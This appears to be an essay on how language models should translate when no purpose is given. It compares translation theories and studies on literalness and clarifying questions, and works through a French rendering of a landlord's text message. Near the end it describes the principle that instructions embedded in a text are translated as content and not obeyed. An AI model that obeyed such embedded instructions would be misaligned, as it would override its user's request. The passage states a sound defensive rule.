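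Sometimes the information needed to translate a sentence is elsewhere in the text. Merx and colleagues used examples from MT-GenEval in which only the previous sentence reveals the person's gender. The table shows how often Gemma 3 used a word of the correct gender, averaged over eight languages.

| What the model received | Correct gender |
|---|---|
| the sentence alone | 47.0% |
| the sentence with the preceding context | 67.5% |
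| the sentence with a self-written brief | 60.7% |
| the sentence with a prepared instruction | 72.9% |

These percentages are somewhat low because the scoring gives no credit for translations that avoid gender and sometimes marks correct ones as wrong, but their order is still informative. The self-written brief did worse than raw context here, though it did better on tone. This is probably because the model wrote its brief about the setting, audience and tone, and often left out plain facts such as "the doctor is a woman". A translation program that replaces the text with a summary of the situation can lose such facts. An obvious next test is to give the model both the brief and the paragraph.

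### The default closeness

Theorists such as Hatim expected a translator without a brief to aim for as much equivalence as possible. Language models stay closer to the wording than people do. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) compared human translations from English into 54 languages with those of six language models and two older neural systems. It scored each translation from 0 (freest) to 1 (most literal) by combining six automatic measures, including how many words pair up between the source and the translation and how similar their grammar is. On a test with idioms, the best measures almost always gave a higher score to a literal version, such as "J'ai d'autres poissons à frire" for "I have other fish to fry", than to an idiomatic one.

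Human translations scored 0.582. The larger Gemma 4 model scored 0.594, and the smaller Qwen3 model scored 0.617 to 0.623, about the same as the older systems in their usual setting. The scale has no natural unit, so the order means more than the size of the gaps. Human translators are also more likely to restructure a phrase, according to research on English and Swedish summarised in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026). *Lost in Literalism* (2025) traces much of the stiffness of language models to their supervised training on existing translations, which are often stiff themselves.

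If so, the closeness is mostly a habit, like that of Vermeer's literalists who did not realise they had a choice. It also disappears easily. Marmonier and colleagues asked the models for a series of translations, each better than the last, without defining "better". The versions generally became freer. By the fifth, the larger Gemma 4 model's closeness score had fallen to 0.525, well below that of the human translators. An automatic error score also got slightly worse between the model's first version and its fifth, although the models did not produce five versions of every text. A request to improve a translation is therefore not neutral, because without a purpose by which to judge when the text is good enough, the model keeps moving away from the source.

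When the models revised human translations, they changed 87 to 99 per cent of them, while human editors had changed about half. The editors were more likely to alter literal passages and the models were more likely to alter free ones, but these tendencies were weak, with correlations of 0.03 for the editors and about −0.1 for most models. Somebody who asks a model to check a professional translation should expect it to make changes almost everywhere, including to wording that the translator chose with care.

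### Questions and alternatives

A model that lacks a fact could ask for it, as ISO 17100 requires translation companies to do, but the evidence suggests that models seldom ask unprompted. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested language models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. The models recognised the ambiguity but rarely asked which meaning the user intended. These were ordinary questions, not translation requests. Users may be even less likely to expect a question back when they ask for a translation.

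Some translation programs are now designed to ask users questions. DeepL, a German company, launched a feature called Clarify in March 2025, according to The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025). DeepL's *Clarify* describes how the program looks for unclear passages and asks about such things as gender, idioms, numbers, dates and specialised terms. The feature works between English and German. An English "doctor", for instance, may be an *Arzt* or an *Ärztin* in German, and users had often complained about such cases. Danielle Saunders, a research scientist at the company, explains in DeepL's account of the project that developers had avoided dealing with ambiguity because they could not know what the user wanted.

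Google Translate instead offers alternative translations with tips on when and why to use each one, a feature announced in February 2026 (Sheets, 2026). A user can tap "understand" for an explanation or "ask" to describe a particular situation, such as the country where the reader lives. The feature started in the United States and India. The tips matter more than the alternatives, because somebody who can't read French can't choose among three French sentences without them. Sheets describes idioms and colloquial phrases as the main use, so it is unclear whether the program would also point out a choice between "tu" and "vous".

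Other programs adapt a translation only when the user acts. Slator's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Translate* reports that users can have a finished translation made more fluent, more formal for business, adapted for academics, or simplified as if for a child. eWeek's *OpenAI Quietly Rolls Out ChatGPT Translate to Take on Google* describes this flexibility as the main difference from older tools. Kagi's translation app has settings for tone, formality and gender, and DeepL lets users pick a formal or informal tone. Such settings work like a short translation brief, but users have to know they exist. An English speaker who has never learned a language with two words for "you" has no particular reason to look for a formality setting, and a fluent translation doesn't show that its level of formality may be wrong.

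Asking the user a question solves that problem but takes up their time, and some evidence suggests that users don't want to spend it. *The Logovista English-Japanese Machine Translation System* (2026) looks back on a commercial program whose developers put considerable effort into letting users resolve ambiguities. Users hardly touched these functions and overwhelmingly preferred fully automatic translation, even when the result was imperfect. However, Logovista asked them to mark the structure of English sentences and to choose between Japanese renderings of a word, which takes some knowledge of grammar or Japanese. Users need neither to say whether the doctor is a woman or whether the reader is a friend.

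## One request without a brief, answered by each theory

Dan's message to Marie makes a good test of the theories, because each supports a slightly different French version. The English was:

> Hi Marie, heads-up: water's off Tues 9 to 12, 4th floor only. Sorry for the hassle! Dan

The versions that follow apply the principles of Nida, Reiss, Vermeer and Nord to text messages, which none of them wrote about. We assume for now that Dan, who knows no French, made the request and will send the result to Marie, who rents a flat in his building in Chicago.

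### Five French versions

A translator who aims at formal equivalence might write:

> Salut Marie, avertissement : l'eau est coupée mardi 9 à 12, 4e étage seulement. Désolé pour le tracas ! Dan

This follows the English almost piece by piece. "Heads-up" is a noun and so is "avertissement", and since the English has no "you", the French has neither "tu" nor "vous". But "avertissement" is also the word for an official warning to an employee, so the casual tone is lost. The time is a bigger problem. "Tuesday the 9th" in French is "mardi 9", so Marie could read "mardi 9 à 12" as a range of dates. The translator could explain all this in notes, but few people want notes on a text message from their landlord.

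For dynamic equivalence, the translator looks for what a French-speaking Dan would have typed:

> Salut Marie, petite info : pas d'eau mardi de 9 h à midi, au 4e seulement. Désolé pour le dérangement ! Dan

Nida's four basic requirements are that a translation make sense, convey the spirit and manner of the original, have a natural and easy form, and produce a similar response. This version meets them all if Dan and Marie are on easy terms. If she moved in last week, "Salut" may strike her as forward. English "Hi" suits almost anybody, so the translator can't tell from it which French greeting would get the same response.

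Reiss's text types give a less definite answer. The message is mainly informative, which puts the content first and leaves the form free:

> Bonjour Marie, l'eau sera coupée mardi de 9 h à 12 h, au 4e étage uniquement. Désolé pour le dérangement. Dan

But Dan also wants Marie to get some water ready and not be cross. A translator who treated the message as operative could add "Pensez à remplir une carafe lundi soir" ("Remember to fill a jug on Monday evening"). That is good advice, but Dan didn't give it, and the verb form commits him to addressing Marie as "vous". In a message this short, choosing between the two functions is hard and changes the translation a lot.

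Under skopos theory, the translator first infers what the message is for. Here it is a friendly warning that Marie will read on her phone:

> Bonjour Marie, petite info : pas d'eau mardi de 9 h à 12 h, au 4e étage seulement. Désolé pour le dérangement ! Dan

This is nearly the same as the dynamic version, as expected when the translation's implied purpose is the same as the source text's. The main difference is "Bonjour", which a friend and a new tenant would both accept.

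Under Nord's principle of loyalty, the translator could write the same French but would also owe Dan an explanation of anything he might not expect. Nord gives such explanations in her own translation of Reiß and Vermeer. In the preface, she explains that she adapted their examples for English readers wherever she could, such as by replacing three German translations of the *Odyssey* with English ones that have the same fault. She says she always marks such changes in the text or in a translator's note. Dan's message has no room for notes, but a language model can put one beside the translation, in English, where Dan will see it and Marie won't.

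The table shows what each position implies for the properties of the English text. "Keep" means the translator preserves the property, and "adapt" means the translator may change it to suit French or the reader. "Ask" means the right choice depends on something only Dan knows. "Flag" means the translator makes a choice and explains it.

| Property of the English | Formal equivalence | Dynamic equivalence | Text types (informative) | Skopos, implied purpose | Loyalty |
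|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no water, on Tuesday, for three hours | keep | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| "9 to 12" as a way to write the time | keep | adapt | adapt | adapt | adapt |
| the number 4, for a tenant in the building | keep | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| the number 4, for a reader in France | flag | adapt | adapt | adapt | flag |
| the casual tone | flag | keep | adapt | keep | keep |
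| the absence of "you" | keep | ask | keep | ask | flag |
| the lightness of the apology | keep | adapt | adapt | adapt | flag |

Where the table has "ask", the translator can still manage without an answer. The versions above avoid the pronoun, and a translator can avoid marking gender in the same way. "Pardon pour le dérangement" means much the same as "Désolé pour le dérangement" but doesn't show whether the writer is a man or a woman.

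### The fourth floor and the lift

The floor number has two rows because it tells readers how high up the floor is and is also the floor's name in that building. English readers in Chicago never need to separate these two uses.

Suppose Marie grew up in Lyon and now lives on the floor whose lift button says 4. A translator who knows the French way of counting floors might write "au 3e étage seulement", since her flat is three storeys above the street. Marie will match the 3 to the lift buttons she sees every day and conclude that the cut affects the people below her. The word "only" makes the mistake worse because it rules out her floor, which will have no water on Tuesday morning.

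Now suppose Marie forwards the message to her sister in Lyon, who wonders how far Marie will have to carry bottled water if the lift is out too. The sister has never seen the button. For her, "troisième" gives the right number of flights, and "quatrième" gives one too many.

Whether to convert the floor number depends on whether the reader will use it to find a place in the building or to picture that place, not on the reader's nationality. A translator who applies dynamic equivalence carelessly could miss this, because the conversion looks like the kind of cultural adjustment the theory recommends. Applied carefully, the theory gives the right result, because a French-speaking tenant should be able to connect the floor number with her own front door, just as an English-speaking tenant would on reading "4th floor".

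"Bouton 4" ("button 4") would be clear to both sisters, but the message doesn't mention a lift, and many four-storey buildings in Chicago have none. Without more information, "4e étage" is the better choice, since a warning about a water cut is usually written to somebody who lives there.

### Did Dan ask, or Marie?

Marie could send the same English message with the same instruction. Her landlord texted it to her, her English is weak, and she wants to know what he wrote. In Nord's terms, Dan needs an instrumental translation and Marie a documentary one.

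Register matters in both cases, but for different reasons. If Dan sends "juste pour te prévenir", he addresses Marie as "tu" without knowing it, and he bears the consequences if she dislikes it. If Marie reads "tu" in a translation she requested, she may conclude that Dan regards her as a friend, when he only wrote English. "Vous" could also mislead her by making a friendly man sound distant. For Marie, the translator does best to leave the pronoun out and add a line in French saying that the tone is relaxed and that English does not distinguish "tu" from "vous".

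The apology changes more. French notices about interrupted services often end with an apology "pour la gêne occasionnée" ("for the inconvenience caused"). If Dan is writing to an elderly tenant he hardly knows, "Toutes mes excuses pour la gêne occasionnée" might be what he needs, although it is much more formal than "Sorry for the hassle!" If Marie made the request, the same sentence would mislead her. She may be deciding whether to complain about a third cut in a month, and she would want to know that Dan apologised in four breezy words.

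A translator can often guess who is asking. The instruction "Translate into French" is in English, so the user is more likely to be Dan. Marie might well have written it in French, or asked what the message meant. However, some programs attach the same English instruction to a button, and a Frenchwoman in Chicago could write it in English herself. A neutral version, such as the one beginning "Bonjour Marie, petite info", works tolerably for both of them. The note depends on the user, since Dan needs an explanation in English of how he will sound, while Marie needs one in French of how he sounded.

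### A wrong date, an insult and a vague promise

Suppose that Dan writes in June 2026 and gives the day as "Tues June 10", which is actually a Wednesday. Formal equivalence requires "mardi 10 juin", which lets Marie notice the problem. The other theories allow more freedom, but none helps the translator determine which half is wrong. A version with only "mardi" would read smoothly but remove the only sign of the mistake. The translator should therefore keep both halves and tell the user about the mismatch, so that Dan can correct the date before sending the message, or Marie can ask him about it.

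Next, suppose Dan adds, "And try not to flood the bathroom again, genius." Nida holds that a dynamic-equivalence translation must accurately reflect the author's point of view, including sarcasm and irony. "Petit génie" would do for "genius". Nida also points out that swear words may come from divine names in one language and from excrement and anatomy in another. The translator therefore has to match the strength of an insult more than its literal meaning.

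If Marie made the request, every position except a very free reading of skopos theory supports keeping the insult, since it is part of what she wants to know. If Dan made it, the implied purpose seems to favour a softer version, because he presumably wants to stay on good terms with her. But the translator infers that purpose from the apology, and the insult is also evidence of what Dan wants. He may be annoyed, or he and Marie may always tease each other. A translator who deletes the insult is relying on the apology alone. Nord and her co-translator softened Fullat's "es para vomitar" without asking him, but they knew his readers and his profession. Someone who has seen only one text message has much weaker grounds for softening it. It is safer to translate the insult at full strength and warn Dan that it may sound ruder in French than he intends.

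The new line also requires a choice between "tu" and "vous". "Try" has to be either "essaie" or "essayez", and "petit génie" sounds odd after "essayez". Here the translator has good reason to ask how well the two know each other.

Finally, suppose that Marie is moving out and Dan writes, "I'll take care of the deposit." He may mean that he will pay it back or that he will work out how much to keep. "Je m'occuperai de la caution" is just as vague. A translator who likes clear sentences might prefer "Je rembourserai la caution", but that is a promise to repay the money, which Dan didn't make, and it could create a legal problem. Nida warns that translators who try too hard to be completely unambiguous can make a simple message sound like a legal document.

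All the positions can support the vague version. The translator usually can't know whether the vagueness is deliberate, but the vague French works in both cases. If Dan was being careful, it protects him, and if he was careless, Marie can ask what he meant, as an English-speaking tenant would. The translator needs to write Dan a note only when French forces a choice between the two meanings. If Marie is the user, the translator should tell her that the English is vague too, or she may blame the translation.

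### Where the positions agree

With no stated purpose, the five positions agree on nearly everything Dan could later have to answer for. Under all five, the translator keeps the day, the hours and the floor as Marie knows it, and none supports adding a promise Dan didn't make. The reasons differ, since formal equivalence requires the hours because they are in the text, while skopos theory requires them because Marie needs them. The positions would no longer agree if Dan asked for a two-word summary.

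The theories differ on how Dan should sound and how much the translator may do to help Marie. The tone, the pronoun and the weight of the apology all depend on a relationship that the English hardly describes. The theories also differ on the added advice about the jug, which only the operative reading supports. The disagreement over the time format is small, because a supporter of formal equivalence would probably accept a change on seeing that "mardi 9 à 12" can mean four days.

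### Stay close, infer a purpose, or ask?

A model asked to translate English into French with no stated purpose could stay as close to the English as French grammar allows, infer a purpose and translate to suit it, or ask the user before translating.

Staying close works well for the vague promise and the wrong date, and it suits Marie when she wants to know what Dan wrote. Another advantage is that a slightly stiff message looks like a translation, so Marie may blame the program for an odd phrase, whereas she will blame Dan if a fluent message has the wrong tone. But staying close fails on "avertissement" and on the time, and it gives no guidance when the French needs a pronoun.

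Inferring a purpose gives the best message when the inference is right. A wrong inference is hard to notice because it produces good French for a different situation. Dan can't read the French, and Marie doesn't have the English to compare it with. A bilingual user would immediately catch "au 3e étage", but Dan has almost no chance of noticing it unless the model's output includes a note about it.

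Asking avoids the guess but takes time. Whether it is worth the trouble depends on how likely a guess is to be wrong and how much harm it would do. If *p* is the chance that the guess is wrong, *L* the harm that would follow and *c* the cost of a question whose answer would prevent the mistake, then asking is better than guessing silently when

*p* × *L* > *c*

The numbers below are invented, and measure harm in minutes of trouble. Let a question cost Dan one minute.

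| What the model would do without asking | Chance of a mistake | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| guess "tu" | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| avoid the pronoun | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
| keep "4e étage" for a likely tenant | 0.01 | 120 | 1.2 |
| choose between Tuesday and June 10 | 0.5 | 120 | 60 |

On these figures, the model should clearly ask about the date. It should ask about the pronoun if the French needs one, but not if a neutral sentence will do. Neutral wording makes it less harmful not to know which pronoun is right, an argument for it that none of the theories makes.

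For the floor, the choice is close, and a note may be better than a question. Suppose a note takes Dan twelve seconds (0.2 minutes) to read and prevents half the mistakes. It then saves 0.6 minutes of expected harm, for a net gain of 0.4 minutes. A question saves 1.2 minutes but takes 1, for a net gain of only 0.2.

The sum does not distinguish between Dan, who has to answer the question, and Marie, who goes without water if the guess is wrong. A program that learns only from Dan's satisfaction will ask too rarely, because he may never hear about a mistake or connect it with the translation. Loyalty is useful here because it means considering Marie's trouble as well as Dan's.

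The wording of a question also affects how easy it is to answer. Asking Dan "Tu or vous?" is useless, but he can answer "Is Marie a friend or mainly a tenant?" in two seconds. Experiments by Merx and colleagues suggest that this kind of description is usually enough for a model. His answer will usually apply to his next message too, so a program that remembers it only has to ask once.

Too many questions or notes would defeat their purpose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company intends its models to behave, warns that repeated requests for confirmation during longer tasks could train users to approve everything automatically. Notes have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that two updates to a ChatGPT model in March 2026 reduced unnecessary caveats and teasing phrases such as "If you want…" at the end of replies. A note on every adaptation in Dan's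 message would be longer than the message, and he would soon stop reading such notes, so the translation should come with a note about a changed floor number but not about "9 h".

Asking doesn't work when nobody is there to answer. For example, a property company might run 400 such messages through a program overnight. The model then has to infer what it can, prefer neutral wording, and leave a note where someone will see it in the morning.

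For Dan's original message, the model should infer only a modest purpose. It can safely assume that he wants to warn a tenant politely, but it doesn't need to assume that they are friends. It can tell him in one sentence that the French is friendly but neutral.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a document about their intended values and behaviour. In that document, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal. A user who asks Claude to make an essay flow better probably doesn't want new content, so changing the argument would be too liberal. In Dan's case, "Mardi 9 à 12" is too literal and the advice about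 the jug is too liberal.

The document also distinguishes what people ask for from their final goals and from "background desiderata", the standards they take for granted and might not mention even if asked about their goals. For example, a programmer expects Claude to keep using the same programming language. Similarly, Dan expects a text message to come back as a text message, without a subject line or a formal closing. Asking "What do you want from this translation?" would probably not bring out such expectations, which is a reason not to rely on questions.

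Askell and colleagues write that if Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. This approach suits the wrong date well. A translator can write "mardi 10 juin" and tell Dan that June 10 is a Wednesday.

The constitution mentions translation in a passage about whom Claude works for. When Claude interprets between two people, the one who wants the translation is its "principal", someone whose instructions it should give weight to, and the other person is not. Claude should still care about the other person's wellbeing. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. If this also holds for written messages, Claude should not delete Dan's insult for Marie's sake when Dan is the user, though it could warn him about it. If Marie is the user, Claude works for her,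 and Dan has no claim to a more flattering version. Nord's principle of loyalty demands more, because the translator owes it to both Dan and Marie, whichever of them is the user.

OpenAI's guidance is more explicit about unclear requests. OpenAI writes that the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. The model should consider people's plausible implicit goals, including those of third parties. It should also assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and so avoid trivial questions. Sometimes a user gives no instruction at all, as when somebody pastes in an error message and hopes for an explanation. Marie might paste in Dan's text in the same way.

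"Bonjour Marie, petite info" is robust in this sense because it is acceptable whether Marie is a friend or a stranger, whereas "Salut" requires guessing that she is a friend.

OpenAI also wants its models to be forthright about anything "a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential", and counts deliberately withholding important information as a form of lying. A model that removed the insult from Marie's translation without telling the user would break this rule. Under another rule, when the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not" or giving contradictory information, the model should lean towards asking before it takes any action that could have serious consequences. Translating "Tues June 10" carries little risk, so the model can deliver the French with a warning. If it were also going to send the message to Marie, it should ask Dan first.

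OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes default behaviour as the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. Context alone can change the defaults for tone and style, but only an explicit instruction can change those for truthfulness and objectivity. These rules concern the model's own replies. Applied to translation, they would let a model infer from context how Dan should sound, but not what he promised. The translation theories divide in roughly the same way, disagreeing about how he should sound but agreeing about what he promised.

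Both companies also distinguish the text from the request. The model should treat instructions inside a document or quotation as information and not obey them merely because they are there. If Dan's message ended with "Reply in English, please", the model should translate those words for Marie and keep writing in French.

Anthropic and OpenAI both come closest to recommending that the model infer a purpose. Neither recommends staying close to the source as a general policy or asking a question before every task. Anthropic reserves questions for "genuine ambiguity" and warns Claude against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, listed asking clarifying questions "when necessary" among the default behaviours. The 2025 version adds stating the assumption, which is more useful for somebody like Dan because he can object without holding up the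 translation.

Dan's "you" is ambiguous by any definition, but a neutral sentence makes the ambiguity harmless. The phrases "genuine ambiguity" and "as appropriate" don't settle whether the model should still mention it, so the guidance leaves the hardest decision to the model. Both companies also say that their models don't always behave as described.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since October 2025. According to OpenAI, the 18 December 2025 update mainly added principles for users under 18. The 18 August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which might include a date that doesn't exist, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. OpenAI's summaries of these updates don't list any change to the rules on unclear requests.
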